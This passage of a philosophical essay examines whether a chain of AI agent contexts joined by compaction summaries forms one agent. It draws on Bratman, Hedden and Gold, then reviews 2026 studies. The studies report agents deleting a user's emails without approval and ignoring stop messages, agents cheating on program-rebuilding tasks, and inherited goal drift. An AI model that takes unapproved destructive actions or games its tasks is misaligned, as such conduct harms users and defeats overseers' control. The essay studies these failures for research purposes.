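If C1 writes the check, the chain is managing itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, but if the firm installs it, someone else is managing the chain. The firm's check may still be a good idea, just as a company may require two signatures on large payments rather than rely on each manager's respect for company policy. But who imposes the check affects what the tracing numbers are evidence of. The harness's rules are part of the chain's procedure, so a rule that the chain adopted, and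 can lift for good reasons, may well be part of how it governs itself. A rule that only the firm can lift is weaker evidence that the chain intends anything.

Bratman compares a person's self-governance over time to people acting together. Your intention this morning and your intention tonight refer to each other and fit together, much like those of two house painters. The comparison is partial, because tonight's intention can't influence this morning's. He therefore rejects the idea of a bargain between earlier and later selves, since the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one cheats. C1 and C3 are in the same position, so they also lack the mutual awareness that shared intention usually involves.

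This one-way structure fits a chain rather well, but it can't show that the chain is one agent. Bratman assumes from the start that the same person acts at each time, and he notes that generations of cathedral builders, who are many people, have a very similar structure. A context that takes up its predecessor's plan for good reasons could resemble either the person in the evening or the next generation of builders.

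### Earlier selves as other people

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden denies that past attitudes have any special authority. He begins with a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a conference where different physicists hold the same range of views seems fine. Hedden thinks this is only because the physicists have different evidence while Frank's stays the same, not because Frank is one person and they are many.

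His theory treats the time-slice, which is a person as they are at one time, as the thing that is rational or irrational. It has two parts:

- **Synchronicity.** What attitudes you ought to have at a time does not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. The past matters only through its effects on your present state of mind.
- **Impartiality.** Your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

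*Individuals as groups, groups as individuals*, an Oxford University Press essay for general readers, explains that on this view, memory is a kind of testimony from a past self, which you should trust as far as you think it reliable. An intention is a command or a piece of advice from that past self. Whether you should follow it depends on how good an adviser your past self was and whether you would lose anything by disobeying.

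This is a surprising way to think about a person remembering breakfast, but it describes contexts almost literally, since C2 knows the manual only from what C1 wrote about it.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one duplicate, both, or neither. We can work out what each duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because their present evidence is enough. The forked billing chain is a more ordinary case. A convention determines whether C3a or C3b continues the original chain, and it would be odd if it also determined what C3b should believe about an invoice.

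Hedden also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given your perspective, which consists of your present mental states. So if C3 has no trace of something C1 once knew, C3 can't be irrational for failing to use it.

### The case against Conditionalization and Reflection

If Hedden is right, two familiar principles of rational belief have to go. Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for updating. When you learn *E* and nothing stronger, your new credence (degree of belief) in a hypothesis *H* should equal your old credence in *H* given *E*:

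P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*)

Conditionalization runs into trouble when people lose evidence. Hedden borrows a case from Frank Arntzenius in which a fair coin toss determines whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, your memory of it will be replaced on arrival by a false memory of the mountains. If you go by the mountains, you are certain of your route while travelling. Once you arrive, you would have the same memory whichever way you had come, so your credence that you came by the mountains should fall to 0.5. But you have learned nothing new about your route, so Conditionalization leaves you certain. Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem. Ten years from now you shouldn't be certain that you had cereal today, but under Conditionalization that certainty can never fade.

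Any context reset could be a loss of this kind. C1 was nearly certain of the invoice rule because it had read the manual. If C2 counted as the same agent and followed Conditionalization strictly, it would have to remain nearly certain even if the record were blank. Hedden instead asks what C2's total evidence supports now, starting from a single rational set of prior probabilities. This depends on a thesis he calls Uniqueness, according to which only one state of belief is rational for any given body of total evidence. His rule gives the same answers as Conditionalization when evidence only accumulates, but it also adjusts beliefs when evidence is lost.

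Reflection is about the future. It requires you to defer now to the beliefs you expect to have later:

P₀(*H* | P₁(*H*) = *n*) = *n*

One of Hedden's counterexamples is someone who expects to believe tonight, after several drinks, that they can drive safely. This gives them no reason to believe it now. Another is someone who won't remember in ten years what they are eating now, which is no reason for them to doubt it today. Similarly, C1 shouldn't start to doubt the manual just because it expects C3 to doubt the rule.

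Adding exceptions for irrationality and lost evidence would fix the counterexamples, but Hedden objects that the principle would still be arbitrary, because we also defer to past selves and to weather forecasters. He replaces it with deference to experts, meaning anyone you believe is rational and has strictly more evidence than you. C1 had the manual, but C2 has seen two invoices that C1 never saw, so neither has strictly more evidence, and Hedden's principle doesn't tell C2 to defer to C1. C2 has to weigh C1's rule as it would weigh a report from a competent colleague who hadn't seen this case.

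Defenders of Conditionalization argue that breaking the rule costs money. In an example that uses the credences from Hedden's version of the argument, C1 has a credence of 0.5 that the sample check will find no errors (*E*) and a credence of 0.75 that the copy is intact (*H*) given *E*. If the check finds no errors, C2 will have a credence of only 0.65 in *H*. A bookmaker offers C1 the first two bets below and, if the check finds no errors, offers C2 the third. Each bet is exactly fair by the credences of the context that receives it, so the bookmaker adds a cent to each offer to make it attractive.

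| | Bet 1 (C1) | Bet 2 (C1) | Bet 3 (C2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check finds errors | $0 | −$5 | not offered | −$5 |
| No errors, copy intact | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| No errors, copy damaged | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |

The chain loses a cent or two less than five dollars whatever happens. Hedden accepts this but denies that it shows the chain is irrational. Two different people with these credences would lose the same amount between them, and nobody would call either of them irrational. He compares the bets to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by defecting whatever the other does, but end up with a result that both like less than mutual cooperation. In his view, neither the prisoners nor the pair they form are irrational. Claiming that the case is different when the two are stages of one person assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

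So the bets show that the firm should avoid letting contexts with different credences bet with its money, but they can't show that C1 and C2 are one agent or that C2 has done anything wrong.

More uncomfortably, Hedden also accepts that a belief can be perfectly rational, though unfortunate, after bias has made someone forget only the evidence against it, provided the bias is gone too. Compaction could quite easily produce such a case. If C1 wants to finish on time and leaves the failed checks out of its summary, C2 will reasonably believe that all is well. Hedden can criticise C1's bias but not C2's belief. A critic who treats the chain as one agent will want to say that the chain deceived itself.

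### Reasoning that takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants Hedden a good deal, including that your present mental states may determine which attitudes you ought to have now. But he denies that this covers everything rationality requires, because reasoning, like motion, takes time. Zeno argued that an arrow never moves because it occupies a single place at each instant, but he wrongly assumed that whatever happens must happen at some instant. A requirement on reasoning may likewise be one that you can break only over an interval, as with the order "Don't move!"

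On Podgorski's view, some norms apply to mental processes such as forming a belief. In his example, his friend Minnie nearly always breaks her promises, but out of superstition she keeps any she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she has promised to come to his party. He starts to form a belief from this evidence about whether she will come, but he will forget the date at the moment the belief is complete. Judged by his evidence at that moment, he should believe that she won't come. Podgorski thinks this is plainly wrong, because he would have had to ignore excellent evidence while reasoning to reach that belief.

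Compaction works in much the same way. C1 writes the summary while it still has the manual, but its successor relies on the summary only after the manual is gone. It would be absurd for C1 to weaken the invoice rule to match the poorer evidence its successor will have.

Another example concerns how mental states are caused. One woman gains some evidence and reasons her way to a belief. In another world, lightning interrupts a second woman halfway through the same reasoning. Elsewhere, lightning happens to put a third woman's brain into that halfway state, and she completes the reasoning. Together, the second and third women go through the same mental states, moment by moment, as the first, but only the first formed a belief in response to the evidence. A chain is like the first woman if C1 writes down half an argument and C2 finishes it because of what C1 wrote, but not if C2 happens to reach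 the same conclusion from a different source.

Podgorski's view is attractive for chains because it doesn't require deciding whether one context is identical to the next. However, two colleagues can also pass a half-finished argument between them. If a causal process of reasoning can run through a written note, the same norms might apply to a chain and to a pair of co-authors, so we would still have to ask whether the chain is one reasoner.

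He also doubts that Uniqueness can explain what is wrong with Fickle Frank. If your evidence includes your beliefs, wild changes in your beliefs also change your evidence, and if it includes only your present experience, it is too limited to support much. This problem is a little less serious for a context, because the text it can use is definite and fairly rich. But later contexts can rewrite the record, so the chain's evidence can still change with its opinions unless the harness protects older entries.

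In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden replies that Podgorski's examples are unconvincing, but concedes that there may be requirements on processes like reasoning. He thinks these would be derivative, so that a way of reasoning would be rational only insofar as it tends to leave people with the attitudes they ought to have at each time.

Plans may need a stronger exception. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm for reasoning over time, a norm of filling in the details of partial plans. He also explores how norms that hold at a single time might explain it. The billing job suggests why a norm over time is appealing. C1 left the method for the payments open. At any given moment C3 could choose it a little later without harm, so it is hard to name a moment at which not having chosen is a mistake,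 yet something has clearly gone wrong if C3 never chooses.

### What remains of the demand for coherence

Suppose Hedden is right and C3 has no special duty to agree with C1. Much less changes for group agency than one might expect.

Many contradictions in a chain exist at a single time. If the record contains P, Q, the link between the three questions and "no second server", all four entries are in force now, even though different contexts wrote them on different days. If these entries are beliefs of the chain, then the chain has inconsistent beliefs now, and Hedden can object to that too. Unlike a person's past belief, which disappears when they change their mind, an old entry usually stays until some context marks it as superseded.

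Stable evidence also produces stable beliefs. If the record preserves C1's reasons and C3 weighs them properly, then on Hedden's account C3 will usually agree with C1, even though no rule requires it to. This makes the quality of the record more important, since nothing else would keep the chain's beliefs steady.

Uniqueness can't stop a chain from switching between equally good options. Hedden accepts that evidence may settle what to believe, but also that rationality doesn't dictate a preference for chocolate over vanilla, and the same seems true of arranging invoices by customer or by date. A present reason can still keep the chain from switching. By the time C3 starts, half the invoices may already be in order by customer, and changing them would take a day. C2 may also have told customers that the new system opens on Monday. These facts would count just as much if a stranger had done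 the sorting and made the announcement.

When C1 has chosen an arrangement but hasn't yet moved an invoice or told anyone, C3 loses nothing by choosing again. Bratman would say that choosing again still makes the chain a little less self-governing, while Hedden would see nothing to criticise.

Pettit's rational unity, unlike Hedden's requirements, is a test of whether a system has beliefs and intentions at all. A series of contexts that kept starting again could fail this test even if each context satisfied every requirement Hedden recognises. No context would be irrational, but there would be no lasting intention to ascribe to the chain. So coherence over time can still be a condition for the chain to be a lasting group agent, even if no context has a duty to another to maintain it. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma have no such duty either, but nobody supposes that they form an agent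 with beliefs of its own.

### Asking what the whole should do

Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, keeps the time-slices and adds the person as a second unit of agency. In her example, before tea you prefer eating one biscuit to none, and none to two. After the first biscuit, you prefer two to one, but still prefer one to none. Later you return to your original ranking. Under standard decision theory, the first slice foresees that the next would eat a second biscuit, and so eats none, even though every slice prefers one biscuit to none.

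An even earlier slice can help by giving away the rest of the packet or betting a colleague that you will eat only one, but in the standard theory it can't help by simply forming an intention. Gold's solution is team reasoning, which economists and philosophers developed to explain cooperation between people. A member of a team asks "What should we do?" and then does their part of the best answer. A time-slice can similarly ask what the person should do over time and what its own part is. It must identify with the person, that is, take the person's goals as its own for this purpose. Caring about the other slices may not be enough.

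An intention then works like an instruction from a director. The director has to work out the best plan, but the others, like actors, only need to know their parts. In a person's case, an early slice works out the plan and later slices remember it. In the billing job, C1 would be the director and later contexts would get the plan from the record. Gold also compares the slices to successive governments, whose laws stay in force until a later government repeals them.

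An example with invented numbers shows what identification adds. Suppose C1, C2 and C3 are each responsible for attaching tracing numbers to their own part of the data, and a developer grades each part for speed. A context scores 3 on its part if it keeps the plan and 5 if it takes a shortcut by leaving out the tracing numbers. The project adds 12 if all three keep the plan, because an auditor can then trace every balance, and 4 if any of them doesn't.

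| Contexts that keep the plan | Sum of their own scores | Project's worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| 0 | 15 | 4 | 19 |

The chain does best when every context keeps the plan, scoring 21 compared with 19 when none does. The worst result comes when only two contexts keep it, because their extra work brings no benefit.

Suppose a context values the project's worth plus its own score, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to both other contexts keeping the plan. If it keeps the plan, its expected value is 3 + 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 7 + 8*p*. If it takes the shortcut, it gets 5 + 4 = 9. So it keeps the plan only if *p* > 1/4. A context that is sure of the others gets 15 by keeping the plan and 9 by taking the shortcut, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. A context would take the shortcut only if it doubted that the others would keep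 the plan.

If the context also counts the others' scores, and its choice doesn't affect what they do, it adds the same amount to both sides and still needs *p* to be above 1 in 4. Gold makes this point about goals that need a minimum number of contributions, like passing an exam. Even if a slice cares equally about every slice, whether it should contribute still depends on what the others do. A context that identifies with the whole instead looks for the best combination of choices, finds that all three contexts should keep the plan, and does its part.

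### Predecessors and successors

The record removes some of the doubt, because C1 and C2 have finished by the time C3 starts, and C3 can see whether their entries carry tracing numbers. If both do, *p* is 1 and C3 keeps the plan. If either entry lacks one, *p* is 0 and C3 may as well take the shortcut.

C2 can check whether C1 kept the plan, but it can't check on C3, which doesn't exist yet, and C1 can't check on either successor. Suppose a successor that finds the plan intact will keep it with probability *r*. Once C2 has seen that C1 kept the plan, the plan is worth continuing only if *r* is above 0.25. C1 needs both successors to keep the plan, so it is worth starting only if *r*² is above 0.25, which requires *r* to be above 0.5. If *r* is 0.4, C2 would continue a plan that C1 wouldn't have started.

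This doubt would disappear if C1 were certain that its successors would read the record accurately and value things as it does. C3 would keep an intact plan, so C2 would too, and so would C1. But compaction might drop the plan, or the firm might switch to a model that treats inherited notes as suggestions. C1 can write down its reasons and make the instructions easy to find, but its notes can't be evidence of what C3 did. Estimating *r* realistically requires measuring how far goals drift between contexts.

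Identifying with the whole doesn't make the doubt go away either. Gold discusses Michael Bacharach's "circumspect" team reasoning, in which a member allows for the chance that others won't identify with the team. Suppose C1 does identify, and each successor will do so with probability 0.8 and otherwise take the shortcut. If the record shows later contexts what earlier ones did, C3 can stop attaching numbers once C2 has broken the plan. The expected total if C1 keeps the plan is then

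0.64 × 21 + 0.16 × 15 + 0.2 × 17 = 19.24

This is slightly better than the 19 the chain gets if every context takes the shortcut. If C3 couldn't see what C2 had done and kept to the plan whenever it identified with the whole, the expected total would be 18.92, and C1 should give up the plan at the start. So a record of what earlier contexts did can make a plan worth beginning, even though C1, which decides whether to begin, has no earlier contexts to read about.

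The firm could avoid this problem by having the harness deduct 3 points for a shortcut. A context that values the project plus its own score would then get 6 from the shortcut and at least 7 from keeping the plan, whatever it expected the other contexts to do. The deduction works like the bet with the colleague or the ropes on the mast. The project would get its 21, but nobody would learn whether any context would have kept the plan without the deduction.

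Gold also thinks that remembering a plan may remind a time-slice that it belongs to a person with longer interests, and so make it more likely to identify with that person. A handover record might do the same for the next context by opening with the purpose of the whole job instead of the next item on the list. This is a guess about language models, but a tester could check it.

She allows that a time-slice which gives in to temptation may be reasoning correctly. Reasoning about means takes goals as given, and a slice's goals depend on whether it identifies with itself or with the person, so this reasoning can't settle which it should identify with. Her possible reasons for identifying with the person are that many human projects take longer than a moment or, following Bratman, that people care about governing themselves over time. A context has a version of the first reason, since its instructions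 describe the whole migration. It has its own score only because a developer decided to grade the parts separately.

But Gold notes that a person's projects may also lead them to identify with something larger than themselves. If C3 cares most about correct balances, it might serve that aim best by abandoning the chain's plan and asking the firm's accountant to take over.

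## What tested AI agents keep and lose between contexts

C1's plan for the tracing numbers was worth starting only if each successor was more than 50 per cent likely to keep an intact plan. A successor can fail to carry out the plan because compaction dropped it, which is a fault in the record, or because the successor has the plan in its text but does something else, which is a fault in how it uses the record. A successor that never received the plan may also do what it required by luck, so a test that measures only behaviour can overestimate how well a chain keeps its plans.

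Researchers published a lot about compaction in 2026, mostly on coding agents. Many of their tests measure whether the agent finishes its task, which is easier than measuring whether later contexts keep to earlier judgments.

### Finishing the job

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave AI agents three kinds of long task: writing the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper, rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour, and training a small language model. They used the same harness for every run and ran each task twice in each configuration. They varied how much text could build up before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, compared with two or fewer at the highest.

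Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on the papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, but its scores for rebuilding programs stayed flat. (The training results varied too much to support a conclusion, and a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely needed compaction.)

The team also tried four alternatives to having the model summarise its own work, and none did better. One of them saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This made little difference to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

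An agent's performance can depend on which model writes the summary. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on the papers, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by more than half, to 0.18, and GPT-5.4's fell by 0.16, to 0.43. Salle and colleagues suggest that Opus's score may have held up because Haiku comes from the same developer. If so, a firm that changes models halfway through a job might lose some performance even if every file is transferred intact.

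Salle and colleagues think the scores held up because these jobs have a fixed goal and leave their results in files. An agent that has forgotten what it did can check those files. Similarly, C3 could compare the two databases to see which invoices C2 had moved. But a contractor who had never heard of C1 or C2 could do the same, and we wouldn't say that the contractor had inherited anyone's beliefs. High scores after compaction show that the work can continue, but they are weak evidence that the chain has beliefs or intentions of its own.

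The same limit applies to several other results on how well agents complete tasks. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes runs that succeeded, compacts them partway through, and checks whether the agent can still finish. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, both to do the work and to write summaries. The trained model scored 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points higher on two coding benchmarks than the original model did with compaction. Salle and colleagues report that Anthropic found clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29 per cent.

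Training for task success may not correct the record's other faults. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for the finished task gives only indirect, noisy information about any single summary, because so much happens after it is written. Leaving "delete nothing from the old database" out of a summary would not reduce the reward if the job finished and no grader checked that database.

### Which instructions survive

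Salle and colleagues also looked at what the summaries left out. The program-rebuilding task has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message, so a later context has them only if the summary repeats them. The harness's summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

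A separate model checked the summaries and found that the first one in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average. By the tenth compaction the figure was 1.93, and by the thirtieth it was 2.65. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule had no way back. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Rules missing from an average summary, out of three |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
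| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

GPT-5.4's average summary therefore left out more than half the rules, but its scores barely depended on how often compaction happened, so the loss wasn't apparent from the scores alone.

When agents cheated in these runs, they started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their text, so losing the rules can't be why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead to the loss of rules, since an agent in the middle of cheating has little incentive to copy out the rule against it. The experiment therefore shows that rules were lost from the records, but not that the losses changed what the agents did.

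Real conversations show a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions with coding agents and extracted 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

In the billing job, "move the payments" would probably survive, because a later context could infer it from the 90,000 unmoved payments. Nothing in the files would indicate "delete nothing from the old database." This is awkward for the view of intentions as partial plans, because plans are supposed to rule options out as well as set goals. A chain that lost its restrictions could still pursue its goals, but it would have lost much of what Bratman thinks a plan is for.

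Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested the revoked signing key, report much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They inserted 15 instructions, such as an order to wait for approval, into 50 texts of about 100,000 tokens from each of three sources, then compacted the texts. On average, only 17 per cent of the instructions survived. Far more survived in shorter texts, around 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent transcripts. Putting an instruction near the end or labelling it as important usually helped too. Instructions about how to reach an answer survived least often under every method.

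The gap between 17 per cent and 81 per cent has several possible causes. Most of Wang and colleagues' compactors were open models or simpler methods, such as keeping only the last five turns, which retained almost nothing. Some of their long texts were also separate conversations on similar topics joined together, so a summariser might have treated an early instruction as out of date. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because no method kept more than 29 per cent of the 126 instructions they took from real software projects. Retention depends on the model, the harness and the kind of text, so neither percentage is a general rate for AI agents.

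In their remedy, a small model reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This raised retention to between 90 and 95 per cent. On test questions with two possible answers, compliance with the instruction rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. Contexts seem to follow most such instructions when they can see them, at least on multiple-choice questions.

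But the list contains only what the user said. It would include the firm's order to delete nothing, but not C1's rule about invoices, which C1 worked out for itself. A chain could then keep following the firm's orders while losing its own judgments at every reset. Those judgments matter at least as much as the orders for group agency, since the question is whether the chain has views of its own.

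### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which of her real emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. In February 2026 that instruction disappeared, apparently through compaction, and OpenClaw started deleting emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her account of running to her computer to stop it.

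In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that the method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". She also said that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, and that she might have missed something. This is her own diagnosis, and by her account it was incomplete.

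The agent's later reply is poor evidence of whether the record kept the instruction. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, this means that the record kept the instruction and the agent ignored it. But Yue's question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same answer even if the record had lost it.

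Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Those messages were new, so either the agent disregarded them or they didn't reach it in time. She had originally given the approval rule only in the chat. The agent afterwards wrote it into its memory file, which effectively survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

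Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of this case. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. We can work out from their counts how often this happened with and without the instruction in the summary:

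| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Most of the failures come from the record passed between contexts. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction "don't act until I tell you to" in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and inboxes, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Before compaction, the same instruction had prevented deletions every time. One possible reason is that a summary can distort the task. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent working from such a summary has to reconcile the instruction to wait with an incorrect description of its task.

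Of the 70 sessions without a deletion, only 23 had the instruction in the summary. A firm would be glad that the other 47 also ended without a deletion, but they don't show that the chain kept its commitment, because the instruction was gone and no longer guiding the agent.

### How small losses add up

Even a fairly good record can lose a lot over a long job. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover keeps a constraint with probability 0.95, that handovers are independent, and that nobody restores a lost constraint. A constraint then survives *n* handovers with probability 0.95ⁿ.

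| Handovers | Chance that the constraint survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

The constraint would need a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving each handover to have a 95 per cent chance of surviving 20. Three constraints that are lost independently would all survive 20 handovers less than 5 per cent of the time.

Real losses don't follow this formula closely. In the program-rebuilding task, the first summary kept about 69 per cent of the rules. If every later summary had kept 69 per cent of what remained, less than 3 per cent would have been left at the tenth compaction, but the actual figure was about 36 per cent. This is probably because the average combines very different cases, with GPT-5.3-Codex losing most rules almost at once and Opus 4.6 keeping most of them. The runs that lasted ten compactions may also have differed from the rest.

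If half of all chains never lose a constraint and the other half keep it with probability 0.9 at each handover, the average for one handover is still 95 per cent. Multiplying that average over 20 handovers gives 36 per cent, but 56 per cent of chains keep the constraint through all 20. A tester therefore has to follow whole chains instead of measuring one handover and multiplying.

If each new context instead receives the constraint from a protected original, earlier misses don't affect later contexts. With a 5 per cent chance of a miss each time, the twentieth successor has the constraint 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that all 20 successors had it is still 36 per cent. A temporary loss may be acceptable for a rule about formatting dates, but a single context without the rule against deleting the old database could delete it.

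### Drift passed on to a successor

Successors can also inherit too much. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective. The agents managed a simulated fund and had instructions to maximise profit. News and messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions instead, and the stocks that served one aim worked against the other.

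The drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*, where *A* is the money in stocks that suit the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that go against it, and *T* is the total budget. An agent scores 0 with all its money in suitable stocks, 1 with all of it in unsuitable ones, and 0.4 with 60% in suitable stocks and 40% in unsuitable ones.

When working alone for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed close to zero drift. The researchers then gave the other models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and asked them to continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when working alone, now drifted too. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason before they answer, generally recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini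 reliably returned to it.

The successors had the instruction to maximise profit in their record throughout, but they also had a long example of an agent doing something else, and some of them followed the example. *Priority to the past* protects judgments that the group has accepted, and nobody in this simulation had accepted a new goal. A successor that copies its predecessor's lapses has a kind of continuity with it, but not what Pettit means by rational unity.

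In a variant of the experiment, the instructions told the agent to minimise emissions until the fund passed a threshold, then switch to profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch, most correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental stocks. After the longer version of the first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

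C3 could make the same mistake. If the firm withdrew the invoice rule, C3 might treat every new invoice correctly but leave C2's credits in place. The chain's books would then be inconsistent with its stated view. Unclear instructions may be part of the cause. GPT-5-mini, for example, did not fully adhere to its goal under a weaker prompt, but consistently did when it was told explicitly that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal.

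Menon and colleagues also tested whether models could abandon a goal they had been pursuing. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to minimising emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too. For a chain of contexts, this tests whether a new instruction can override a record full of the old behaviour. Pettit's account requires that ability as much as it requires steadiness.

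An earlier study of the same simulation, *Technical Report* (2025), examined why agents drift. The researchers put more weight on pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever its earlier text looks like, than on distance from the original instruction. Drift was lower when they replaced the first phase with a long message that repeated a single token, which suggests that distance alone doesn't explain it. Pattern-matching would explain why agents that continue from a bad transcript tend to behave badly too.

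These successors, however, received the full transcript, which a later context in a chain by definition does not. A summary might leave out the bad example and so stop the drift, or it might present the drift as the plan, as the inbox summary did with the deletions. We can't tell from the trading experiment which is more likely. The effect also varied a great deal in Menon and colleagues' second simulation, set in an emergency room, so their results don't establish a general probability that a successor keeps a plan.

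### Whether an assigned role lasts

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (David Fraile Navarro, October 2026) investigates how the agent called Paul came to treat Paul as somebody else. Paul regularly received a "heartbeat", an automatic message asking it to check whether anything needed doing. When the harness supplied the persona on every turn, there were no failures in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation. This was evidence against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona.

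The next experiment supplied the persona only at the start, as the faulty harness had done, and kept the whole conversation history. After one to 15 heartbeats, a person greeted the agent. It failed in 37 of 40 sessions, by denying that it could communicate with the user, treating Paul as a third party, or answering with the heartbeat code. It failed in none of the 20 matching sessions that supplied the persona every time. More heartbeats didn't make failure more likely.

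The agent didn't always treat Paul as someone else after losing the persona text. It did so in none of the 20 sessions where it had just had a conversation with a person that mentioned Paul many times. Restoring the text stopped the agent from treating Paul as someone else in all ten sessions of one test. In another test, it returned the agent to the Paul persona within the same conversation in five out of five cases.

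Normal conversation could also hide the change. When the user greeted the agent without using the name Paul, it replied sensibly in all ten sessions, and then said in all ten that it was Claude when asked directly who it was. In other sessions the user corrected the agent and it seemed to recover. Only one of 18 such agents then spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in the control group. (These last counts use a classification that Fraile Navarro introduced after the planned one proved ambiguous, but the planned one gives a similar result.)

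These results come from a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, which still had the full history in its context, so they mostly show how agents use the information they have. They also matter less for group agency than they might seem to, because a chain isn't a persona. It can keep its obligations when its persona changes, just as a company still owes its suppliers money after changing its name.

In the more worrying sessions, the agent treated a message as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, and so as not something it had to deal with. Suppose the record says "Sam has told customers that the new system opens on Monday", and C3 takes Sam to be a different agent. C3 then knows about the promise but may not see it as one it has to keep. Gold thinks a time-slice must identify with the person before it asks what the person should do, and a context that reads its own chain's record as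 someone else's correspondence hasn't identified with the chain. However, Fraile Navarro tested names and replies, not whether the agent kept Paul's promises.

In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied a single agent, Ada, a research assistant whose harness adds a written description of its values and voice to every session. Tanner looked for early signs that Ada was losing its character as its context grew longer. With little other text in the context, Ada began its answer to a challenge about its identity with "I" in all 50 samples. With 155,000 tokens of filler, it began with "This", as the underlying model does without the description. But Tanner's own ratings of Ada's answers stayed at five out of five.

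The apparent hidden drift in the first-word test may come from repetition, because the filler was the same bureaucratic passage over and over. With that filler, Tanner also found a small decline in how much Ada's answers to different questions differed from one another. That decline disappeared with varied filler, at least up to 150,000 tokens, but nobody has repeated the first-word test that way. The study also covers only one agent, which its author rated and which contributed to the research. It provides no good evidence that a long job by itself wears a role away. If anything, Ada is a weak second example of a role that lasts when the harness keeps restating it.

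### Commitments that are never active together

Paul's history contained his name without making the agent speak as Paul. A related problem arises when every commitment is available at some point, but never at the same time as the others. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give an exact account of it. They look at a window of consecutive steps, such as a few model calls, and distinguish two conditions:

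- **Occurrence.** Each commitment is active at some step in the window.
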